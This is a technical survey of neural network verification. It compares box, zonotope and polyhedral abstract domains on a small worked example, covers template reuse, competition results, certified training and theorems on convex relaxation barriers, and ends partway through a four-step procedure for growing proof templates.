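"More precise" has at least three meanings in neural network verification. Ranking the domains by increasing precision, from boxes through zonotopes to polyhedra, is reliable for only one of them.

### Three meanings of "more precise"

The ranking is right about expressiveness, meaning the shapes a domain contains. Fischer and colleagues call one domain more precise than another if it can express every shape in the other. Every box is a zonotope, and every zonotope is a polyhedron. DeepPoly and zonotopes can't be ranked this way, because some zonotopes are not DeepPoly shapes, and Singh and colleagues note that zonotopes cannot capture DeepPoly's enclosures of an unstable ReLU.

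Transformer precision concerns how tight a shape the verifier actually finds. A domain may contain an excellent shape that its transformers never produce.

A verifier's proof rate is the share of a set of properties that it proves. This rate depends on the network and the properties as well as the domain. Fischer and colleagues call one verifier more precise than another if it proves at least one property that the other can't, so two verifiers can each be more precise than the other.

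Boxes and DeepZ are such a pair, as three properties of the example network show. All three are true, since y lies in [0, 2].

- **y ≤ 3.5.** Every box that contains the reachable triangle also contains (2, 2), where y = 4, so no box at this layer can prove the property. DeepZ proves it, because its octagon gives y ≤ 3.
- **y ≤ 2.5.** DeepZ fails too. But the zonotope domain contains a valid template, the rectangle with 0 ≤ a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ a1 − a2 ≤ 2. Its centre is (0.5, 0.5) and its generators are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1). It contains the triangle, has area 4 where the octagon has 7, and gives the exact range of y.
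- **y ≥ −0.5.** Boxes prove this one, with y ≥ 0. DeepZ only finds y ≥ −1, even though every box is a zonotope.

The two cases need different remedies. A better zonotope transformer would be enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. No improvement to the box transformers will prove y ≤ 3.5, so the verifier has to change the domain or split the problem. A single split works here. If x2 is between 0 and 1, then z1 is at most 2 and z2 is at most 1, so boxes give y ≤ 3. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half of the input region.

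The next table collects the ranges from the previous two sections.

| Method | Range of y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≥ −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | [0, 4] | no | no | yes |
| DeepZ | [−1, 3] | yes | no | no |
| box and DeepZ, ranges intersected | [0, 3] | yes | no | yes |
| constrained zonotope | [0, 3] | yes | no | yes |
| polynomial zonotope | [−0.75, 2.5] | yes | yes | no |
| DeepPoly (lower slope 0) | [0, 3] | yes | no | yes |
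| CROWN (lower slope 1) | [−2, 3] | yes | no | no |
| triangle relaxation, or one star set | [0, 3] | yes | no | yes |
| both neurons relaxed together | [0, 2] | yes | yes | yes |
| general polyhedra, split star sets, hybrid zonotopes with binary terms | [0, 2] | yes | yes | yes |

Many of the methods give an upper bound of exactly 3 because they enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape. The lower bounds vary much more, and the worst one comes from a polyhedral method. The example has only two hidden neurons and symmetric ranges, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a real network, but it shows that a more expressive domain can give a worse bound.

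### Memory and time

A box for a layer of n neurons takes 2n numbers. Its affine step takes two matrix-vector products, so a box analysis is about as much work as running the network twice. Lemesle and colleagues likewise count about two operations for each operation of the network.

A zonotope in n dimensions with m error terms takes n(m + 1) numbers to store. The affine step multiplies the weight matrix by the centre and by every generator, which is about as much work as running the layer on m + 1 inputs. Since unstable neurons keep adding error terms, later layers take longer than earlier ones.

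Besides the network's weights, DeepPoly stores only a few numbers for each neuron. Back-substitution accounts for its running time. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, Singh and colleagues put the work on the order of n²·L per neuron, and so n³·L per layer. The neurons in a layer don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel.

In a network with 784 inputs and seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, the affine step into the seventh hidden layer takes 80,000 multiplications with boxes. With zonotopes it takes up to 79 million, a maximum reached when all inputs vary and every earlier neuron is unstable. Full back-substitution for both bounds of all 200 neurons in that layer takes about 143 million.

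Measured times do not follow these counts closely. Das and colleagues timed the three domains on 750,000 queries to one network for handwritten digits. DeepPoly took 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as boxes, so DeepZ was only about 18 per cent slower than boxes. This is probably partly because each query let only some of the pixels vary, so the zonotopes started with few error terms. The analysis also ran on a graphics processor, which handles large matrix products efficiently. On one convolutional digit network, boxes were slower than DeepZ, taking 8,752 seconds against 4,781, so the timings evidently depend on the implementation as well as the domain.

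Methods that need a linear program for each bound, such as the triangle relaxation and star sets, usually take longer than any of these. General polyhedra are too large to compute on wide layers.

### Testing whether one shape lies inside another

To use a stored template T, the verifier must test whether the shape S computed for a new query lies inside T. Fischer and colleagues classify the possible combinations of S and T as follows.

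| Stored shape T | S is a box | S is a zonotope | S is a DeepPoly shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | easy | easy | easy |
| DeepPoly shape | linear program | infeasible | linear program |
| zonotope | infeasible | infeasible | infeasible |

The difficulty of checking that S lies inside T depends mostly on T. S lies inside T if it stays on the right side of every face of T. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so for a layer of 200 neurons the test takes 400 comparisons. A zonotope can have far more faces than generators. With only 10 neurons and 20 generators, it can have 335,920 faces.

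A DeepPoly shape has few inequalities, but they refer to neurons in earlier layers, so the test needs a linear program. This program runs in polynomial time in theory, but Fischer and colleagues consider it too slow in practice because the test is only worthwhile if it takes much less time than finishing the analysis.

Verifiers that reuse proofs therefore tend to compute with zonotopes and store boxes. Checking whether a new zonotope lies inside a stored box loses no precision, because the zonotope lies inside exactly when its own bounding box does. Computing that bounding box takes only a sum of absolute values for each neuron. If the check fails, the verifier continues from the original zonotope.

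The template loses precision. In the example, the octagon proves y ≤ 3.5, but its bounding box has a1 and a2 both in [−1, 2], which allows y = 4. Shrinking the box about its centre to [−0.75, 1.75] for each neuron makes it valid, but the smaller box excludes the reachable point (2, 0), so it can't serve as a proof for the full input region. It does work for smaller regions. If both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, DeepZ puts a1 and a2 in [−0.5, 1], which is inside the box.

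One intermediate option is a zonotope with as many independent generators as neurons. It becomes a box after a change of coordinates, so the inclusion test needs only an extra matrix multiplication. The rectangle that proves y ≤ 2.5 has this form. Fischer and colleagues mention such shapes as a possible replacement for bounding boxes but didn't use them.

### Boxes and DeepZ on the same networks

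Das and colleagues compare proof rates on an unusually large scale in a study on reusing templates. The underlying task is to prove that changing any three pixels of an image leaves its classification unchanged. A digit image of 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one by one, so a tool called Calzone generates queries about larger sets. If the classification stays the same however the pixels in a larger set change, it also stays the same for every set of three within it.

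For each network, the experiment used ten images and up to 75,000 queries per image, or up to 750,000 in total. It ran without the exact solver that Calzone normally falls back on, so the results reflect the abstract domains alone. The table gives the percentage of queries proved, with DeepZ before the slash and boxes after it.

| How the network was trained | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
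|---|---|---|
| standard training | 96.5 / 89.7 | 54.3 / 13.0 |
| PGD (training on adversarial examples) | 92.6 / 86.7 | 58.1 / 14.4 |
| CURE (certified training for several kinds of perturbation) | 44.5 / 31.5 | 94.8 / 82.7 |
| certified patch defence, medium network | 92.4 / 94.6 | 97.6 / 98.9 |
| certified patch defence, large network | 88.4 / 92.8 | 95.2 / 97.7 |
| certified patch defence, convolutional network | 84.5 / 84.5 | 85.3 / 96.8 |

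DeepZ proves more than boxes do on all six networks in the first three rows, sometimes four times as much. On the six networks trained with certified patch defence, boxes prove more on five and tie on one. A second query generator, CoverD, gave nearly the same pattern. Although there are many queries, they come from only ten images per network, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

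Das and colleagues report this reversal without explaining it, but it may come from how the transformers handle unstable neurons. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], boxes give the exact output range, [0, u], while DeepZ gives the wider range [ul/(u − l), u]. DeepZ also tracks relations between neurons, but these help only if later layers combine the neurons so that some contributions cancel.

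Suppose the example network computed z1 = x1 and z2 = x2, with the rest unchanged. The two neurons then share no input, so nothing cancels in y = a1 + a2. Boxes give the exact range, [0, 2], while DeepZ gives [−1, 2].

Certified patch defence trains a network with box bounds, adjusting the weights until those bounds prove that changing a small patch of pixels can't alter the classification. Box bounds ignore cancellation, so training can tighten them only by finding weights that rely on it less. On such a network, tracking relations adds little precision for DeepZ, which still loses precision at every unstable ReLU. Standard and PGD training don't compute box bounds, so they don't penalise weights that rely on cancellation.

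Certified training alone isn't enough to reverse the order, as the results for CURE show. CURE trains networks against other kinds of perturbation, whereas the patch defence trains them against something close to these queries, in which a few pixels change arbitrarily. Das and colleagues left out networks from two other certified training methods, SABR and TAPS, because they did so poorly on these queries.

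Running both domains, as PyRAT does by default, would find every proof that either one finds. But boxes took about 80 per cent as long as DeepZ on most of these networks, so running both on every query would take nearly twice as long as running DeepZ alone.

### What the 2026 competition adds

The VNN-COMP 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report show how much a tool's performance depends on what it adds to its abstract domain. The main track had 24 benchmarks, and the best tool on each received 100 points. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, Vibecheck 2,279 and PyRAT 1,814. Tools also earn points for counterexamples, so the number of properties proved is a better measure of how well the shapes work.

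α,β-CROWN, Bright and SuperSimple all rely on CROWN-style linear bounds. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and gives up if neither proves the property. Comparing it with the other two comes close to a test of polyhedral verifiers that share a domain. The table adds PyRAT, which uses zonotopes.

| Tool | Splits into cases | ACAS Xu | Small image classifiers | CIFAR-100 | All benchmarks |
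|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | 139 | 25 | 127 | 1,982 |
| Bright | yes | 133 | 23 | 89 | 1,026 |
| SuperSimple | no | 54 | 21 | 0 | 544 |
| PyRAT | yes | 139 | 24 | 88 | 1,586 |

A single round of bounds without splitting proves 21 of the 25 properties that the best tools prove on the small image classifiers, which have seven layers of 250 neurons, but well under half on ACAS Xu. The totals are harder to compare because Bright supports fewer kinds of network and entered fewer benchmarks, and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

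Splitting the input region can make up for a loose domain if the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, and Agate proved 85 of their properties by propagating only boxes and repeatedly dividing the input region, compared with SuperSimple's 54. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel barely tightens the bounds, so tools for image networks usually split on unstable neurons instead.

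Totals also don't show which properties each tool proves. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, found that the top verifiers complement one another more than any one dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances on fully connected networks that the other did not.

### Why training with loose bounds works so well

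Certified training puts a verifier inside the training loop. For each training image, the verifier computes an upper bound on the network's loss over the input region, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this bound. Researchers judge the resulting network by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves that the classification is robust.

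Baader and colleagues report that training with boxes has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations. This is surprising because tighter bounds are closer to the loss that training is meant to reduce.

A 2022 study by Nikola Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties that a bound needs for training to reduce it effectively. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights should not make the bound jump. The other is sensitivity, or how strongly the bound reacts to such changes. Of the relaxations they studied, only boxes did well on both.

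The example network shows how continuity can fail. Suppose training adds the same small bias δ to z1 and z2. Their ranges become [−2 + δ, 2 + δ], and the verifier picks the slope of each lower bound by area. If δ is just below 0, it picks slope 0 and finds that y ≥ 0. If δ is just above 0, it picks slope 1, and the lower bound on y drops to about −2, even though the network has hardly changed. The box bound is 0 in both cases.

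Fixing the slope in advance would remove this jump, so continuity can't be the whole explanation. Sensitivity is harder to illustrate on two neurons. In DeepZ and DeepPoly, the slopes at each unstable neuron depend on its range and therefore on all the earlier weights. The bound multiplies such slopes across layers, so adjusting one early weight can affect the final bound in complicated ways.

Boxes are loose on a network trained without box bounds, but training with these bounds favours weights that make them fairly tight, as the patch-defence results suggest. Baader and colleagues note that this restriction on the weights severely reduces clean accuracy.

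They argue that tighter relaxations could still outperform boxes in training if someone solved the optimisation problems, because tighter relaxations can analyse more functions exactly. With x1 fixed at 0, the example network computes |x2|. For x2 in [−1, 1], boxes give [0, 2], while DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the exact range [0, 1]. No ReLU network that computes the absolute value has an exact box analysis on every interval. Baader and colleagues prove that DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can analyse every convex piecewise linear function of one variable exactly, given a suitable network. Training with these relaxations could therefore give access to a larger set of networks that are easy to verify. That benefit to training is still a hypothesis, and the guarantee does not extend to functions of several variables.

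As of 2026, boxes still dominate. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places box propagation at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the use of boxes for training and tighter bounds for complete verification, and mentions recent attempts to make tighter relaxations easier to optimise.

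The leading methods no longer train on the full box bound alone. SABR propagates a smaller box placed around an adversarial example. This gives up soundness during training, which is acceptable because a sound verifier checks the finished network. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the box bound and the loss on an adversarial example. Both methods constrain the weights less than the full box bound does, to recover some clean accuracy.

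Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that earlier papers on these refinements usually compared one configuration per method, although every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead ran an automated search for each method's best trade-offs, with the same search budget for all. They found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially for larger perturbations. SABR generally did better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. They compared only box-based methods, so it remains unclear whether training purely with tighter relaxations would catch up under equally careful tuning.

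Networks trained this way can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, one of which reaches 83.5 per cent clean and 66.0 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. With 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. For the widest CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255, it timed out on 14 per cent of the images.

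## Properties that no convex shape can prove

In the example network, the reachable set after the ReLU is a triangle. A triangle is convex, so every true limit on y has a convex proof at that layer, even though many verifiers fail to find it. Some other networks have true properties that no convex shape at a certain hidden layer can prove. Neither a better transformer nor a richer family of convex shapes helps to prove these properties.

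### A reachable set with a gap

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with the same inputs as the example network, x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. It computes

v1 = −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5 and v2 = −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5,

u1 = ReLU(v1) and u2 = ReLU(v2),

y = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

The last line takes another ReLU layer, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

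The pairs (v1, v2) fill a rectangle with corners (2, −1), (−1, 2), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). The ReLU leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, because neither coordinate is negative there. It moves every other point onto the axes, as far out as (2, 0) and (0, 2). The reachable set is therefore the triangle plus two line segments, one along each axis from 1 to 2.

On the small triangle, y equals 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1. On the spike along the u1 axis, y equals u1, which is also at least 1, and the other spike is symmetric. The true minimum is 1, so the property y > 0.5 holds.

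However, any convex shape that contains the tips (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where y is 0. The shape must therefore include this point to meet the prefix obligation but exclude it to meet the suffix obligation, so no box, zonotope or polyhedron at this layer can meet both.

The smallest convex shape around the reachable set, its convex hull, is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is also the reachable set of the example network. If we attached the same final layers to the example network, the input (1, 0) would lead to (1, 1) and then to y = 0, which violates y > 0.5. The two networks would have the same convex hull and the same final layers, but the property would hold for only one of them, so a proof that relies on the hull alone cannot establish it.

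The difficulty is specific to this layer. Before the ReLU, the reachable set is a rectangle, and an exact analysis of the suffix proves the property from it. This analysis is harder because the suffix then includes the ReLU. A chain with one convex shape per layer always fails because it needs a convex shape after the ReLU. A non-convex template would still work, since the reachable set itself meets both obligations.

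This problem does not arise for bounds on an output when the network has a single hidden layer. If the suffix is affine, its extreme values over the hull also occur at points of the original set, so taking the hull does not loosen the bounds.

### The general theorem

Mao and colleagues study the most precise convex relaxation that works layer by layer. At each layer, it takes the polyhedron found so far and returns the convex hull of all pairs of layer input and output, with every neuron considered jointly. This hull takes too long to compute for wide layers, but if this relaxation cannot prove a property, no other layer-by-layer convex relaxation can.

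The proof first shows that constraints from later layers never remove points from an earlier layer. This holds because each constraint links only neighbouring layers, and soundness requires every point entering a layer to have an output. So once (1, 1) is in the shape, it stays there. The lower bound therefore cannot exceed the minimum of the suffix over the hull of the reachable set. In the example, this minimum is 0.

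To make the error as large as some chosen number E, they build a network that first maps the input region onto a number t between −1 and 1. The next layer outputs u1 = t + 1 and u2 = ReLU(t). As t increases, the point (u1, u2) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The midpoint of the two ends, (1, 0.5), lies off this path but inside its hull. The last layers compute

2E·|u1 − 1| + 2E·|u2 − 0.5|,

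which is at least E on the path and 0 at the midpoint. The lower bound is therefore too low by at least E. Reversing the sign of the output gives the same error for upper bounds. The construction works for every input polyhedron with more than one point.

Multiplying a network's output by 1,000 also multiplies its absolute error by 1,000, so a large error can come simply from large output weights. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the computed range is wider than the true range by any chosen factor. They use a path on which u1·(u1 + u2 − 1) is always 0 but is positive at some points inside the path's convex hull. A network that closely approximates a large multiple of this product has a narrow true range and a wide computed one.

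The absolute-error result extends to activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

### Relaxing several layers together

The relaxation includes the point (1, 1) because it handles the first ReLU and the final layers separately. A stronger method could take the convex hull of r consecutive layers at a time. If r equals the network's depth, the bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues show that setting r to any fixed fraction of the depth below 1 does not guarantee exact bounds, and that the error can again be arbitrarily large.

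Inserting enough layers that copy their input between the part that creates the gap and the part that reacts to it keeps the function the same but prevents any group of r layers from reaching from one part to the other. The example has five layers if affine steps and activations count separately. Adding seven copying layers brings the total to 12, and groups of six can't span the copies. With 55 copying layers, even groups that cover 90 per cent of the resulting network can't span them.

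The construction rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks, a limit Mao and colleagues call the universal convex barrier. It does not model a realistic network, because a verifier could recognise and delete such layers.

### Can a different network for the same function help?

The single-neuron barrier is less severe, since it does not stop other methods from finding the convex proof of y ≤ 2 in the example network. Hadi Salman and colleagues described this barrier in 2019 and found that on many networks even the triangle relaxation left a substantial gap between the share of images it proved robust and the upper limit on that share.

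One response is to look for another network that computes the same function and is easier to analyse. Baader and colleagues ask which functions can be computed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs. The answers for continuous, piecewise linear functions of one variable are as follows.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
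|---|---|---|---|
| boxes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |
| all neurons in a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

Boxes can give exact bounds for an increasing function because it is a sum of increasing steps. Two nested ReLUs can represent each step, one cutting it off at the bottom and the other at the top. Every step is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' bounds gives the true bounds of the function.

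For a given convex function, the triangle relaxation is exact for more networks than DeepPoly. A standard construction uses one ReLU for each bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for every combination of directions, so the number of networks for which it is exact grows exponentially with the number of bends. DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact for only one network of a closely related form.

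With two variables, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, max(x1, x2). The obvious network computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and the upper line of the triangle gives

max(x1, x2) ≤ x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The true maximum is 1, the function's value at the corner (1, 1), because the function never decreases as either input increases.

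Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network avoids the problem. A finite network bends along finitely many lines, so some point with x1 = x2 has a neighbourhood in which every neuron either is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. There, they can replace the whole network with a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x1 − x2) without making the triangle analysis less precise. The result is the obvious network again, for which the analysis isn't exact.

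### What boxes cannot bound exactly

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit for boxes using a data set of three numbers. The network should classify them by the sign of its output, which should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so one can require robustness at every radius below 1.

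A network that achieves this has a positive output between −1 and 1 and a negative output just outside. By continuity, its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, there is an interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 for which the box analysis returns a range containing 0, so the analysis cannot prove that the output is positive there.

The central step of the proof concerns addition. Suppose the inputs −1 and 1 lead to the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3), which both have sum 4. Their midpoint (2, 2) also has sum 4 and lies strictly inside the smallest box around the two pairs, so a strictly smaller box is enough to produce the value 4. The rest of the proof traces this smaller box back to a smaller interval of inputs.

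Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) describe a paradox in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*. Every data set has a network that classifies it robustly, but for some simple data sets there is no network whose robustness can be proved with boxes.

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger result that allows a margin between the regions. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, alternate their classes, and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, boxes cannot prove robustness with radius α around all of them. This threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

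### Networks that boxes bound almost exactly

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a theorem that seems to contradict this. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network approximating f such that, for every box of inputs in the region, box analysis of the network returns a range whose ends are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box.

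The construction divides the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a subnetwork outputs 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. The scaled outputs add up to approximately f. Each subnetwork adds bumps over rectangles of a fine grid and caps the sum at 1. A bump is 1 on its rectangle and falls to 0 just outside.

Rectangles of many sizes each get their own bump, so the bumps overlap. If f is clearly above the slice on a whole query box, one rectangle contains the box, and its bump is exactly 1 there. Cutting off the sum removes whatever the other bumps add. The analysis loses precision only at slices close to the true minimum or maximum. There are at most two such slices at each end, so each end is off by at most δ.

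This doesn't contradict the three-point theorem, which requires a single network to have proofs at every radius below 1, whereas here the suitable network depends on the radius. Suppose the classifier is f(x) = 1 − |x|. At radius 0.9, f is at least 0.1 around the point 0 and at most −0.1 around the other two points, so boxes can prove all three cases for a network with δ = 0.05. At radius 0.99 the margin shrinks to 0.01, so the proofs need another network with a smaller δ.

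The convex barrier concerns a given network, so it doesn't rule out verifying a different network that computes nearly the same function. The function in Mao and colleagues' example is continuous and has a minimum of 1. With δ = 0.4, some other network stays close to this function and has a lower bound of at least 0.6 under box analysis, which proves y > 0.5 for that network. The proof extends to the original network only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

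The approximation can become exact when networks compute with floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for every function rounded to such numbers, some floating-point network has an exact box analysis on every box with coordinates between −1 and 1. The continuity argument fails here because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers, so an output can jump from negative to positive between neighbouring inputs. The theorem holds even for networks without a non-linear activation function, because rounding is non-linear.

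None of these theorems provides a practical way to obtain the network. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the 2019 result to most common activation functions, but its construction has exponential size. Converting any network into a close one that boxes bound well would let a single box analysis approximate the original network's range. The paper proves that this conversion is harder than any NP-complete problem if NP and coNP differ, so no efficient construction exists under that standard assumption.

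Mirman and colleagues present the limits they prove as an explanation for why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues report best accuracies on CIFAR-10 of over 99 per cent for ordinary networks and under 63 per cent for provably robust ones. The three-point theorem supports this explanation only weakly, because it rules out proofs at radii arbitrarily close to the class boundary, while benchmarks test one fixed radius. If a continuous function classifies all the regions of a benchmark correctly with some margin, there is a network that boxes can verify. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network being trained is too small or the optimiser has failed.

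### Adding neurons to the network

Mao and colleagues show that their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact on a given input region if one adds neurons to the network without changing its outputs there. In their example, y lies between 1 and 2, so one can append the layer

w = 1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2).

For real inputs, w equals y. The relaxation still allows y to fall to 0, but it keeps the output of the first new ReLU minus that of the second between 0 and 1, so w lies in [1, 2].

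However, building this layer requires the exact bounds, 1 and 2. With the wrong bounds, the layer would change what the network computes. For example, if it were attached to the example network with the same final layers, where y can be 0, it would turn that 0 into a 1. We therefore need a proof of the property before we can know that the new network is equivalent to the old one. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical and use it to show what networks can express.

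They also contrast it with single-neuron relaxations, which cannot be exact for any network that computes max(x1, x2). That result is about exact bounds on every box of inputs, whereas the added layer works for one region fixed in advance. For one region, even box analysis succeeds if the ReLUs are nested, as in 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 1)), which it bounds within [1, 2] whatever range it has for y.

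The maximum function separates the two kinds of relaxation. If a verifier relaxes ReLU(x1 − x2) jointly with both inputs, it finds the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives max(x1, x2) ≤ 1. This joint relaxation is also exact on every other box of inputs, and it needs no added neurons or prior knowledge of the answer. The k-ReLU method misses the inequality because it groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one.

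### Splitting the proof into several shapes

A verifier can also leave the network unchanged and split the problem. In Mao and colleagues' example, splitting by the signs of v1 and v2 gives four pieces.

| v1 | v2 | Values of (u1, u2) | Minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | 1 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | 1 |
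| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | the point (0, 0) | 2 |

Each piece is convex and shows that y ≥ 1. The proof is now a set of shapes. Every input must lead into at least one of them, and every shape must be safe. The fourth shape is unnecessary because the other three already contain (0, 0).

The choice of abstract domain still matters after the split. Boxes prove the property for three of the four pieces, but not for the triangle in the first row, because the smallest box around that triangle contains (1, 1).

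Branch and bound, the method behind most leading complete verifiers, makes such splits only as needed. It first tries to prove the property for the whole region with a fast incomplete verifier. If that fails, it checks whether the suspected counterexample is real. If it isn't, the method picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem in which the neuron's input is at most 0 and another in which it is at least 0, and repeats the process on each. The subproblems form a tree. Once the property is proved at every leaf, it holds for the whole region, because each split covers all cases.

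For y > 0.5 with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, the tree looks like this:

1. The whole region has the lower bound 0, so the verifier splits on v1.
2. The part with v1 ≤ 0 leads to the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The bound is 1, so this part is finished.
3. The part with v1 ≥ 0 leads to the small triangle and one spike. Their hull contains (1, 0.5), where y is exactly 0.5, so the verifier splits again, this time on v2.
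4. Both new parts have the bound 1.

This tree has three leaves instead of four. Cutting the input region at x2 = 0 reduces the proof to two shapes, because the convex hull for each half gives y ≥ 2/3, which is enough for the property though not the exact minimum. The best split isn't known in advance, and a poor choice can make the tree much larger.

### How large the proofs become

With n unstable neurons, a branch-and-bound tree can have up to 2^n leaves. Mao and colleagues show how much the choice of relaxation can affect this number, using a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another. Branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) leaves to find the network's exact output range on inputs between 0 and 1, which is 512 leaves for ten inputs and more than half a million for 20. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splits,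 and for this network the number of constraints it adds grows linearly with d.

They also prove that this relaxation never needs more leaves than a single-neuron one in the worst case. Their comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, which guarantees exact bounds. A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop much earlier. With two inputs, for example, the triangle relaxation proves max(x1, x2) ≤ 1.5 without splitting. The exponential difference therefore applies to finding exact ranges and may be much smaller for a property that holds with some margin.

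Switching to trees, sets of shapes or any other proof format probably cannot keep every proof short. Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a proof of polynomial size that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The order in which a verifier visits the subproblems matters mainly when the property is false, since one real counterexample ends the search. For a true property, every leaf needs a proof, so a different order doesn't make the tree smaller. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that first visits the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. In the paper's small example, this reduces the number of visits from seven to five. On 690 problems with image classifiers,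 the tool was up to 25 times faster than existing ones on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, with the clearest gains on false properties.

The convex barrier means that a complete verifier can't rely on a fixed convex relaxation alone. It is not a measure of how often verification fails on trained networks, because the proofs use networks designed to cause failure. Mao and colleagues suggest using joint relaxations of several neurons in certified training and in branch and bound, where they would reduce the number of subproblems, but they did not test either use. Joint relaxations take longer for each subproblem, so having fewer subproblems does not guarantee a faster proof. Claudio Ferrari and colleagues had already combined joint relaxations with branch and bound in 2022, and got better overall results by applying the joint relaxation before they began splitting.

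## How much of a shape the proof needs

A shape that proves a property usually has slack. The triangle in the example network still proved y ≤ 3 after we raised its limit on a1 + a2 from 2 to 2.5. A verifier can use the slack to enlarge the shape so that it covers more queries. Researchers have also used it to simplify proofs by removing neurons that the proof doesn't need.

### Maximal valid templates

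Ugare and colleagues call a valid template maximal if no larger valid template contains it. There can be many maximal templates. For the property y ≤ 3 in the example network, a box after the ReLU is valid exactly when its upper bounds add up to at most 3. Among boxes with only non-negative values, [0, 1.5] × [0, 1.5] is maximal, and so are [0, 1] × [0, 2] and infinitely many others.

The first of these has the largest area, 2.25, but a query whose shape is [0, 0.5] × [0, 1.8] fits only in the second. Instead of maximizing area, Fischer and colleagues therefore aim to choose at most m valid templates so that as many query shapes as possible fit inside at least one. They consider an exact solution infeasible because even checking the safety of a single candidate exactly is NP-complete.

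Finding just one maximal template also takes too long. With a box analysis, one could push each face outwards as far as the proof allows. A box for 200 neurons has 400 faces, so ten trials per face would take 4,000 runs through the suffix. Proving that a digit image withstands any change to a 2 × 2 patch of pixels takes only 729 queries, so the search would take longer than the work it is meant to save. Zonotopes don't have a fixed list of faces to push, because they can grow along new generators.

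### Growing a template from an input region

Fischer and colleagues instead enlarge the input region, which has a single setting, ε. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Search for the largest ε for which the verifier proves the property when every pixel may change by up to ε.
2. Propagate that region to layer k and take the resulting zonotope.
3. Replace the zonotope with its bounding box.
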